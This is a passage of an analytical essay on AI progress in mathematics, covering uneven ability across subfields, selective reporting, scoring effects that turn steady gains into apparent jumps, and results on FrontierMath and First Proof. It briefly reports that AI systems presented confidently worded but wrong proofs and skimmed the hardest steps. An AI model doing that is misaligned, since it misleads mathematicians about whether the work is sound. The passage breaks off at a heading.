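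Two other results suggest that models know a great deal of standard mathematics in every subfield. On *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored about 90%. Their accuracy was fairly stable across five subject areas, though scores that high leave little room for differences. When Arnal and colleagues ran their test without giving the models the textbook proofs, Claude Opus 5 solved 200 of the 341 tasks, compared with 204 when it had the textbook. They attribute the small difference to how much mathematics the models already know.

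If recall matters this much, a model's success on a problem will depend on whether the key step has been published, and its results could vary as much between two problems in the same subfield as between two in different subfields. The average for a subfield would then depend on how many of its open problems can be solved by applying one known result. Models would do poorly in algebraic geometry if Litt is right that its well-known problems usually need new theory.

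Newly invented objects are the extreme case, because models have almost nothing about them to recall. Litt said he could think of ten new notions of "space" from the last ten years. He considers it a big open question whether a model good at algebraic geometry can cope with algebraic geometry plus one new idea. If it can't, this weakness would matter most in subfields that often change their basic definitions. None of the tests by subfield settles this. Astra introduced new definitions in most of its solutions, but it was formalizing material from established courses and reference works.

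### Too few models to generalize from

Some of the apparent pattern may have nothing to do with mathematics. Litt pointed out that only three or four models could solve problems reasonably well, and that they solved much the same ones. He suggested treating a model as if it were one mathematician, who is bound to be good at some things and bad at others. If one mathematician were weak in algebraic geometry, we would not conclude that the subject was especially hard for humans.

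The November results support his view of how similar the models are. Astra solved 281 tasks, and the other eight models together added only one. The problems solved by different groups of people overlap much less. In the *Soohak* trial, the best human team solved 30 of the 79 problems, and the other four teams together added ten. The contrast is large, although the two tests are too different for an exact comparison.

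How much models overlap in the questions they solve can depend on how many attempts they get. In Leipzig, the models in the final stage had a single attempt each and all failed the same four questions, but weaker models had already solved two of those four in an earlier stage, when they had 20 attempts. Models may therefore differ more in what they can solve occasionally than in what they solve reliably.

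The models' weaknesses are real, and a mathematician who wanted help with algebraic geometry in January 2026 would have been disappointed whatever the cause. But the models are similar, and a differently trained one could have different weaknesses, so these are a poor basis for prediction.

### Which problems people try

The number of AI results in a subfield also depends on how many of its problems people try to solve with AI. Suppose AI can solve a tenth of the open problems in both combinatorics and algebraic geometry, and companies try 500 problems in the first and 50 in the second. They will announce 50 results in combinatorics and five in algebraic geometry, and AI will seem ten times as good at combinatorics. A fair comparison would require knowing how many problems the companies tried in each subfield.

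The most popular list of targets, the problems of Paul Erdős, is skewed in the same way. Quanta Magazine describes these problems as a central proving ground for the AI companies. Many of them are in number theory and combinatorics because those fields interested Erdős. The list is also easy to use because Thomas Bloom's website collects the problems in one place.

The need to check answers also favours some subfields over others. Epoch AI's Open Problems collection accepts only problems for which an ordinary program can verify a proposed solution. Litt told Epoch that some areas of algebraic geometry have no such problems. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, adds that the rule favours counterexamples. A disproof of the Riemann Hypothesis would qualify, because a program could check a number that violates it, but a proof would not.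 Bloom, who is also on the board, warns that even if AI solved the entire collection, this might be because such constructions are especially suitable for AI.

Companies also choose which results to publish. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, covers high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, operator algebras, extremal combinatorics and several parts of computer science, but not algebraic geometry. OpenAI calls the ten a selection, so the omission could mean that the model failed in algebraic geometry, that nobody asked it to try, or that its results there seemed less exciting. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 further problems across most areas of mathematics. This makes a total inability in any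 large subfield less likely, but readers cannot calculate success rates without a record of failures.

Independent tests avoid this problem but often have too few questions per subfield. *LemmaBench* (2026), which draws its questions from new research papers, had 60 lemmas in combinatorics and two in number theory in one week's sample, so a model could only score 0%, 50% or 100% in number theory. The first First Proof test had ten problems, ranging from algebraic combinatorics to symplectic geometry (Anthropic, 2026), so it covered mathematics broadly but gave almost no information about ability in any one subfield.

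Selection can account for much of the difference in headlines, but not for the gap in the November test, where the results include every attempt. In that test, eight models solved at most one of eight tasks from one course, while several of them solved every task from another.

### Whether the profile will even out

Toner argues that AI may stay jagged for a long time, even as it improves. She gives four main reasons. Some tasks are harder to check than others, so companies can't train on them as intensively. Some depend on information that is hard to put into a model's input, such as which colleague to ask when the official guidance is out of date. Some involve opponents who try to make the system fail. And some are physical. She adds that AI could still become better than people at most or all things in the long run. She advises paying attention to the order in which abilities arrive and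 the time between them, instead of considering only where the trend ends.

Her last two reasons hardly apply to pure mathematics, which needs no laboratory and has few people trying to sabotage the work, so one might expect AI's ability to vary less within mathematics than across the economy. Her first reason applies to the difference between proving a statement and choosing one, but only partly to the difference between subfields, because Lean can check proofs in any subfield that people can formalize. Her second reason applies more than it might seem to. Litt said that mathematicians struggle to put their intuitions about an object into words, so papers contain them only in a very compressed form. Subfields that rely heavily on this unwritten understanding would be harder for a model to learn from the literature.

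One reason to expect ability to even out across subfields is that the leading systems are general models, so an improvement in reasoning or in the use of Lean should help in every subfield. The November results look like an example. Among the sources with at least eight tasks, success rates ranged from 13% to 100% for Claude Opus 5, the second-best model, and from 41% to 100% for Astra. Astra made some of its largest gains where the other models were weakest, as in algebraic geometry and tensor categories. Part of this narrowing is automatic, because a model that already solves everything in one subject can improve only in the others. A harder set of theorems might bring the unevenness back.

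Toner also describes a broader argument for levelling, in which AI that can do AI research fixes whatever it is bad at. She says this argument might be right. In mathematics, it requires a way to measure progress on each weakness. A system could easily measure its progress in filling gaps in Lean's libraries, but measuring whether it had become better at inventing definitions would be much harder.

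One forecast of lasting unevenness has already done badly. Romik wrote in 2026 that for at least the next year, AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and would lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects. The November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is neither short nor a counterexample. On the other hand, Bloom expected each new model to bring a new class of problems within reach, so that solutions would arrive in batches with long quiet periods between them, and Litt also expected a burst followed by a lull. If they are right, the profile will change shape with every release, and a subfield that looks safe one year may not be safe the next. (An average over all subfields would hide most of this.)

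The evidence so far suggests that AI's ability to prove precisely stated theorems is evening out across subfields. Litt's clearest example of a weak subfield was out of date in less than a year. The evidence does not show that AI's ability to build theories is catching up with its ability to prove theorems. Subfields that are mostly theory building could therefore remain behind for longer, even if AI becomes equally good at proving theorems in every subfield.

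### Comparative advantage

Uneven ability could leave work for mathematicians even if AI becomes better than they are in every subfield. Suppose that in a week an AI system can prove 20 results in combinatorics or four in algebraic geometry, and a mathematician can prove two in combinatorics or one in algebraic geometry. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up five results in combinatorics for each one it proves in algebraic geometry, while the mathematician gives up only two. Economists say that the mathematician has a comparative advantage in algebraic geometry.

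If the system divides its week equally between the two subfields and the mathematician works on combinatorics, together they produce 12 results in combinatorics and two in algebraic geometry. If the mathematician switches to algebraic geometry and proves one result there, the system needs only a quarter of its week to prove the other. It can spend the rest on combinatorics and prove 15 results. Together they then produce three more results in combinatorics and the same number in algebraic geometry.

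Burnham sketched a future of this kind, in which people move towards the mathematics that AI happens to be bad at and a few of them guide the rest. Litt saw no reason to think AI would overturn the usual logic of comparative advantage, but he noted that this logic depends on limited resources. In the example, the system has only one week. If more time costs $400 a week, anyone can buy another result in algebraic geometry for $100. The mathematician's weekly result is then worth $100 to an employer who wants only proofs, much less than a professor's weekly salary. Litt thinks mathematicians are also valuable because they understand the subject, which this calculation leaves out.

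The gain also depends on AI ability being uneven in a different way from people's. Suppose a new model can prove 10 results a week in algebraic geometry and still proves 20 in combinatorics. In the time it takes to prove one result in algebraic geometry, it could prove two in combinatorics, and the same is true of the mathematician. It then no longer matters which subject the mathematician works on, even though the AI system is still twice as productive in combinatorics.

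## When steady improvement looks like a jump

In the November 2026 test of formal proofs, eight models proved at most one of eight theorems from an algebraic geometry course, and GPT-6 Astra proved six. Such a large lead may not mean that ability jumped, because the score also depends on the test's rule for turning ability into a score. Under some common rules, steady improvement produces a score that stays near zero for years and then rises sharply. Other rules hide sudden gains inside a smooth average. Simple arithmetic can show both effects, but not which one occurred in a particular case.

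### Long proofs

Suppose a proof has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole proof is then right with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.003% when p is 0.90, 37% when p is 0.99, and 90% when p is 0.999.

Now suppose that the system improves steadily, and its error rate at each step halves every year:

| Year | Steps correct | 100-step proofs correct | Longest proof with at least a 50% chance |
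|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.003% | 6 steps |
| 1 | 95% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 2 | 97.5% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 3 | 98.75% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 4 | 99.4% | 53% | 110 steps |
| 5 | 99.7% | 73% | 221 steps |
| 6 | 99.8% | 86% | 443 steps |

Someone who tested single steps would report slowing progress, because the yearly gain shrinks from 5 points to about 0.2. On 100-step proofs, they would see almost nothing at first and then a rise of 45 points in two years. Proof scores rise by an average of 4 points a year from year 0 to year 2, so the trend predicts 12% in year 3. The actual score is 28%, a four-year jump by AI Impacts' measure, even though the error rate halved that year just as it did every year.

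The last column roughly doubles each year. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the general formula: a system that gets each step right with probability p can complete about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps with success rate s. They use it to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to stall while the length of the tasks a system can complete is still growing exponentially.

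The score on 100-step proofs also levels off, so extrapolating from its steepest years would soon give estimates that are too high. By then, the success rate on 1,000-step proofs is climbing, from 4% in year 5 to 21% in year 6 and 46% in year 7. Steady improvement can therefore look like a series of jumps as longer and longer proofs become feasible.

### When errors are not independent

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects one, but neither is true in practice. In an extreme case, a system might write 100 proofs of 100 steps each, with 99 proofs flawless and the other wrong at every step. It would get 99% of its steps right, so the formula would predict that 37% of its proofs were correct, when 99% were.

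Errors can also be concentrated in a few places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small fraction of the tokens in a model's output are much more error-prone than the rest. The same idea applies to proofs. If a proof has n steps, of which k are hard, and the error rate is a at the hard steps and b at the others, the chance of success is

(1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a proof has five hard steps, each with a 10% chance of error, and every other step has a 0.01% chance. A 100-step proof then succeeds 58% of the time, and a 1,000-step proof, also with five hard steps, succeeds 53% of the time. Someone who applied the shorter proof's average error rate to every step of the longer one would predict a success rate of only 0.6%. The First Proof referees often found that AI systems had handled routine steps in detail and skimmed over the hardest one, so real proofs may be more like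 this example than like the table. In that case, success would rise more gradually as systems improved. Halving the error rate at the five hard steps would raise the 100-step proof's success rate from 58% to 77%.

A system that can find and fix its errors can do far better than its accuracy at each step suggests. If it is right 90% of the time, but has a perfect checker and three independent tries at every step, it fails at a step only 0.1% of the time. Its success rate on 100-step proofs rises from 0.003% to 90%. A new scaffold could therefore raise the success rate more than the six years of progress in the table did, without any change to the model. Lean can serve as the checker, but it only tests whether a step is valid, and a valid step may not bring the proof any closer to completion. Without such help, systems may be poor at recovering from errors. The *International AI Safety Report*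 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) lists recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading systems still struggled with.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then showed it one word per turn and asked it to keep a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right, but the accuracy of even the best one in that trial, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 turns. If it had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, it would still have been at 86%. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100.

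Reasoning models did not have this problem. When all the steps were given in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without written working, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. This looks more like a real jump in a narrow skill than an effect of the scoring.

Researchers have also tried to infer how errors build up by measuring how success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, the length of task it completes 50% of the time, and the longest task it could complete 80% of the time would be about a third as long. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he later concluded instead that agents become less likely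 to fail as they get further into a task.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such data can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of failing at each step on half of all problems and a 0.1% chance on the other half. It completes 67% of 10-step proofs, 55% of 20-step proofs and 45% of 100-step proofs. Going from 10 steps to 20 lowers the completion rate by 12 points, but the next 80 steps lower it by only 10. The system seems to make fewer errors as it goes on, but only because it has already failed on nearly all the hard problems. To separate the two explanations, researchers need repeated runs of the same task and, ideally, versions of it at different lengths.

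### Problems of similar difficulty

Scores on a benchmark can shoot up even if each answer takes only one step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a logistic curve to relate scores to ability:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope, α, depends on how much the problems differ in difficulty. If the problems are all about equally hard, α is large, and a model that can solve one can soon solve nearly all of them. The score goes from 5% to 95% when C rises by 5.9 ÷ α.

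Suppose ability rises by 10 units every year, and two benchmarks each have a difficulty of 130. The problems in one are similar in difficulty (α = 0.6), while those in the other vary widely (α = 0.06).

| Year | Ability | Score with similar problems | Score with mixed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0% | 14% |
| 2 | 110 | 0.0% | 23% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 4 | 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 140 | 99.8% | 65% |
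| 6 | 150 | 100% | 77% |

Going from 5% to 95% takes just under a year on the benchmark with similar problems and almost ten years on the mixed one. Epoch AI, which uses this formula to combine many benchmarks into one index, notes that when the curve is steep, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, and models soon reach the top of the scale.

The mixed benchmark is a better guide to long-term progress, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that its results are noisier, because spreading the questions over many levels of difficulty leaves few at each level. If 100 problems cover ten levels equally, a system near the middle may find most of them trivial or impossible, and its score then depends mainly on luck with the other 20 or 30.

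A curve like this does not show that ability rises smoothly, because nobody observes C directly. Researchers estimate it from scores, assuming that a single number can represent ability and that the curve has this shape. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* states that the first assumption is false but makes it for simplicity. If researchers assumed a different curve, the same scores could imply uneven growth in ability.

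Medals have an even sharper threshold, and it changes from year to year. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Epoch AI pointed out that the score needed for gold depends only on how well the human contestants do. Full marks on four problems had been enough in three of the previous ten years, while the others required five. An unchanged system that solved exactly four problems every year would have won gold in three of those years and missed it in the other seven.

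The mix of problems also affects the result. AlphaProof failed to solve both combinatorics problems in 2024, but only three of the previous ten contests had included two combinatorics problems that hard. With the same ability, it could have won a better medal in a year when the problems suited it better.

### Trying every problem on a list

When a company runs a system on a long list of open problems, the public mostly hears about the ones it solves. If the system has an independent chance r of solving each of 700 problems, its chance of solving at least one is 1 − (1 − r)⁷⁰⁰.

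| Success rate per problem | Expected number of solutions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1% | 7 | 99.9% |

If the success rate rose tenfold each year, the company would probably find no solutions in the first year, have an even chance of finding one in the second, and find about seven in the third. The claim that AI had never solved an open problem could go from true to clearly false in a year or two, even though the success rate had been growing at the same pace.

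Paying for more attempts can have the same effect as greater ability. A system with a success rate of 0.01% that makes ten independent attempts at each problem also has about an even chance of solving at least one. The chance is the same if ten companies each run such a system through the list once and only those that succeed announce their results. A reader who hears about one solution can't tell whether it took ten attempts, which implies a success rate of 10%, or 10,000, which implies 0.01%.

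Companies have little reason to publish how many times their systems fail, because the number makes the systems look worse and may not interest anyone outside the field. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI warned that Google might release AlphaProof's results only if they were impressive. Even a detailed account of a success may not be enough to calculate a success rate. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite the published account of an August 2026 result about the Riemann zeta function, in which the model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. To calculate the rate, one would also need to know how many other problems people had given the model. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask researchers to report failures too, along with the model and the date, so that others can repeat the attempt with later models.

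A model also has to fail many times before its failures are strong evidence that it can't solve a problem. Epoch AI's forecaster ran OpenAI's o4-mini-high 100 times on one of the combinatorics problems that AlphaProof had missed, and it never found a solution. A system with a 1% chance of success would fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time, so the test can't distinguish a model that will never solve the problem from one that might solve it on the next attempt. If a later model solved it once in 100 attempts, it could be slightly better than o4-mini-high or no better at all.

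The pace of progress also depends on whether the problems are about equally hard for the system. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean a 0.1% chance on each of the 700 problems, or a 10% chance on seven of them and no chance on the rest. Either way, the first run through the list has about a 50% chance of producing at least one solution. After 50 runs, the system would have solved about 34 problems in the first case. In the second, it would most likely have solved all seven of the easier problems, and would then make no further progress however much the company spent.

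Evidence from other work suggests that the second case is closer to the truth. METR, a research organisation, has run many AI agents several times on the same tasks, most of them in software. Zhao cites an analysis of its data in which all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Success therefore depends heavily on which task the agent gets, and trying again helps less than the simple formula implies. Open problems in mathematics may differ, but a burst of solutions to problems on a list is weak evidence that the same system will solve more.

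### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers argued about many of these effects long before AI was solving open problems. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. Arithmetic was a leading example. On a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying small whole numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. The paper listed many other cases and suggested that still larger models might acquire abilities that nobody had yet seen.

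Wei and colleagues also saw that scoring could partly explain the jumps. On six of the tasks, the probability that small models gave to the right answers rose with model size, while their scores stayed close to chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete at best, because abilities also seemed to emerge on tasks where the model only had to choose between a few options.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring explained most of these apparent jumps. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95% as it grows. If only a perfect answer counts, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. If the test counts wrong digits instead, the average falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, and even the smallest model appears to have some ability at arithmetic.

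Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted wrong digits, the sudden rise became smooth. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but set many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two kinds of score, one that required an exact answer and one that gave full marks or nothing on multiple-choice questions. The researchers assumed that errors in different digits were independent. They acknowledged in a footnote that this is false, but the approximation still matched the general pattern of the results.

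Later experiments found sudden changes that persist under a different score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their scores with their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On four sets of questions, including primary-school mathematics problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For two multiple-choice sets, the researchers also used a continuous score, the probability that the models gave to the right option, and it began to rise at the same point. Performance then climbed gradually, but anyone who had extended the earlier flat line would have missed the start of the improvement.

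Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, proposed an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, with different random starting points, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two distinct groups, depending on whether they had learned to handle longer numbers. The groups remained distinct when the researchers used a continuous score. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

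If 40% of models succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the most common outcome changes from failure to success, although the probability of success has risen by only 20 percentage points. A company that trains only one very large model at each size sees one outcome per size, so it might see a sudden breakthrough or a gradual improvement, depending on luck.

By November 2026 researchers had not settled on either of the original positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all. It is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect sudden changes inside the model. The experiments also mostly concern how ability changes with model size or the amount of basic training. Much of the recent progress in AI mathematics has come from reinforcement learning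 and better scaffolds, so forecasters cannot assume that it follows the same pattern.

### Averages that hide jumps

An average can make sudden progress look steady. In the earlier example, ten subfields each jump from 0 to 100 in a different year, but their average rises by exactly 10 points a year, so the jump formula gives zero every time.

The result would be less tidy if the jumps came at random. If each subfield is equally likely to jump in any of the ten years, a given year has a 35% chance of no jumps, a 39% chance of one and a 26% chance of two or more. But if the average covers 1,000 separate skills instead of ten subfields, it will usually rise by 9 to 11 points a year. An average over many small jumps is therefore smooth even when their timing is random.

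Something similar happens inside language models as they train. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models of five sizes, with ten training runs of each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability the model gave to the right number stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task.

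Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that breakthroughs happen often throughout training but are hard to see because training loss combines everything the model is learning into one number. When they broke the loss down by groups of similar examples, they found abrupt improvements that the smooth overall curve had hidden.

An average can also hide movement in opposite directions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines six sets of questions on which abilities seemed to emerge. As models grew, performance on the easy questions rose, fell and then rose steadily, while performance on the hard ones fell before it rose. If a rise in one group cancels out a fall in the other, the average stays flat, then rises sharply when performance on the easy questions starts to improve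 again.

An average hides jumps in individual subfields only if they come at different times. If a new general model reached expert level in all ten subfields at once, the average would jump too. Astra's gains over other models in several weak subfields suggest this is a real possibility. So a smooth average is some evidence against a jump across all of mathematics, but hardly any evidence about what will happen in a particular subfield.

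### Ability and usefulness

Someone using AI may have good reason to care about the all-or-nothing score, even though Schaeffer and colleagues called emergent abilities a mirage. A 100-step proof with one irreparable error does not prove the theorem, however good the other 99 steps are. A score that gives partial credit may be better for tracking how fast AI is improving, but the share of usable proofs is a better measure of how useful it is today. It can therefore help to distinguish a jump in ability, where the underlying skill gets far ahead of its earlier trend, from a jump in usefulness, where the value to users gets far ahead of its own.

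Suppose a mathematician needs five days to prove a typical 100-step lemma and one day to check a proof that AI has written. If the AI proof is wrong, she has to write her own. If the AI's success rate is p, trying it first takes her 1 + 5(1 − p) days on average, which is less than five only if p is above 20%. Using the success rates from the table of 100-step proofs, she would need 5.6 days in year 2 and 4.6 in year 3. She would therefore ignore AI in year 2 and use it for every lemma in year 3, even though the error rate at each step only halved between those years, as it did every year. By year 6 she would need only 1.7 days per lemma.

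Faster checking could have the same effect even if the model's proofs did not improve. If the AI system wrote its proofs in Lean and she needed only ten minutes to confirm that the statement was right, AI would be worth trying in year 1, when it succeeds 0.6% of the time, ignoring the cost of running it. In practice, that cost would often matter more than her ten minutes. Still, progress in formalization could make AI useful to many mathematicians before it became much better at finding proofs.

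A jump in ability may also make little practical difference. Suppose that after year 6 a new training method raises the success rate from 86% to 99% in one year. This requires the error rate at each step to fall by a factor of nearly 16, which would have taken about four years at the old pace. Yet the mathematician would save only about another two thirds of a day per lemma, because she still needs a day to check each proof.

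People also need different levels of reliability. Someone looking for ideas might be happy with a system that is right 8% of the time, while someone who wants to build on a proof without reading it might find even 86% far too low. Use across the profession would therefore rise more gradually than any one person's use. But if many people have similar needs, they could start using AI within a year or two of each other.

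A smoothly falling error rate would be little comfort to someone paid to write proofs like these, because their employer could go from having no use for AI to preferring it within a year. Measuring errors at each step might have given them some warning. In year 2, the system still failed on 92% of complete proofs, but its error rate per step had already fallen by three quarters.

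## Results on fixed sets of problems

Judging whether AI has improved steadily or in jumps requires scores on problems fixed in advance, so that failures count as well as successes. The International Mathematical Olympiad, FrontierMath and First Proof have each produced more than one round of scores since 2024. Epoch AI set up two collections of unsolved problems in 2026. All these series are short, and in most the problems, the grading or the kind of AI system tested changed partway through.

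### The Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and its companion system got full marks on four problems and scored 28, one point short of gold. In 2025, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI scored 35, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark the model's proofs. A Google model also scored 35, and the contest's own coordinators marked its proofs.

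The gain of seven points, or one problem, understates how much changed between the two contests. Unlike AlphaProof, the 2025 models worked from the ordinary text of the problems and kept to the contest's time limit. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, so nobody can say whether 35 was higher than one should have expected. The scale also had little room left, since a perfect score in 2026 would add only one more problem, however much AI had improved at research in the meantime.

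### FrontierMath and its errors

FrontierMath was meant to be much harder, so that scores would have more room to rise. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Nearly all the problems are unpublished. OpenAI paid for the collection, and one of its models later came close to a perfect score on Tier 4.

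Problems this difficult are also difficult to write correctly. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes faults that Epoch AI found in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One problem had an error in its marking program, and marking the old answers again gave five OpenAI models credit for it. The other had an error in its statement. Epoch AI corrected the statement and retested every model that had scored above 10%, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the problem. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both problems, which raised its score on the 50-problem tier by about four percentage points, although the model had not changed.

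In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. On 12 June it released a corrected collection of 338 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left Tier 4 with 43 problems.

The errors also affect how to interpret earlier estimates. In October 2025, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, and Epoch AI's Greg Burnham estimated that less than 70% were within their reach. Some of the remaining problems may have been out of reach only because their official answers were wrong.

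### The Tier 4 scores as log-odds

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. It reached about 32% in February 2026, 48% in May and 97.6% in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the first and last figures, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last to 98%.

Percentage points are a poor measure of progress here, because a system that already scores 95% can gain at most five more. A common remedy is to convert each score p to its log-odds:

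log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Log-odds are zero at a score of 50% and have no upper or lower limit. If scores follow the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses to relate them to ability, equal gains in ability add equal amounts to the log-odds, whether the score is near 5%, 50% or 95%.

| Date | Best score | Log-odds | Rise per month since the previous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | −2.94 | |
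| February 2026 | 32% | −0.75 | 0.31 |
| May 2026 | 48% | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.71 | 0.95 |

The last interval looks the fastest, at three to four times the earlier rates. From July 2025 to May 2026, the log-odds rose by an average of 0.29 a month. Four more months at that rate would have taken them to 1.07, a score of 74%. The actual log-odds were 2.64 higher, which by AI Impacts' measure is a jump of about nine months of progress at the old rate.

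This is weak evidence that ability jumped, mainly because the first three scores come from the old problems and the last from the corrected ones. A system could get credit for a problem with a wrong official answer only by making the same mistake. If a third of the old Tier 4 problems had wrong answers, a score of 48% on the old set would mean that the system had solved 72% of the sound problems, and the earlier scores would become 7.5% and 48%. The review's figure of a third is for the whole collection, so the share in Tier 4 could be higher or lower.

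With these figures, the log-odds rose by 0.35 a month in the first interval, 0.34 in the second and 0.69 in the third. Extrapolating the trend then gives 91% for September instead of 74%, and the jump shrinks from nine months to four.

The remaining jump depends on very few problems. Two of the 43 problems are public, and Astra's 97.6% means it got 40 of the other 41 right. A trend prediction of 91% corresponds to about 37. If Astra had missed three problems instead of one, its log-odds would have been 2.54 instead of 3.71, and the jump, adjusted for faulty problems, would have been less than a month. If it had missed none, its log-odds would have been infinite. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The score at the other end of the series also depends on very few problems, since 5% of 50 is only two or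 three.

The kind of system also changed, since the 48% in May came from a system with several parts rather than a single model. Such a scaffold usually raises a score, so a single model would probably have scored lower that month. Correcting for this would make the progress between May and September look faster, so not every flaw in the series is evidence against a jump. But estimating the correction reliably would require running the May system's base model alone on the corrected problems.

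The best systems clearly improved a great deal in 14 months. On the adjusted figures, they went from solving one in 13 sound problems to solving 40 in 41. The series is too short, and has been altered too much, to show that they improved much faster at the end.

### First Proof: ten lemmas and a week

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct argument, so FrontierMath can't show whether a system can write a proof that mathematicians would accept. To test this, Abouzaid and colleagues posted the ten First Proof questions, mostly lemmas, in February 2026, along with an encrypted copy of the answers. Anyone could try the questions for a week, using any system and any amount of human help. The organisers did not supervise the attempts or grade the results.

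They had already tried the questions on the best public models, which proved two. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that amateurs and professional mathematicians then spent the week building scaffolds in which several models looked for one another's mistakes, and solved only one more. OpenAI and Google did much better with their own systems. Each posted attempts at all ten problems. Five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. Each company solved problems the other had not. Across all attempts, AI solved between six and eight of the ten, depending on how one counts partial and disputed proofs.

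The companies' systems also produced confidently worded proofs that were wrong. OpenAI at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, then withdrew the claim after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Mohammed Abouzaid said some of the errors were ones no human who knew what the words meant would make. Daniel Litt complained that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

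OpenAI's result was not fully autonomous. The company's researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising earlier. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed drafts back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. Google said its method involved no human intervention, but outsiders could not check this claim.

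According to the OpenAI researcher James Lee, the model was still in training when the problems appeared, and at first it solved problems 9 and 10. As training continued, it solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. If the later solutions came from training and not just from extra attempts, the model more than doubled its score in about a week. People outside the company would have seen this as one sudden improvement when the model was released.

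Nobody outside the companies could tell why they had solved up to eight problems when everyone else had solved three. They might have had better models, better scaffolds or more human help than they disclosed. The organisers designed the next round to remove this uncertainty.

### The second round

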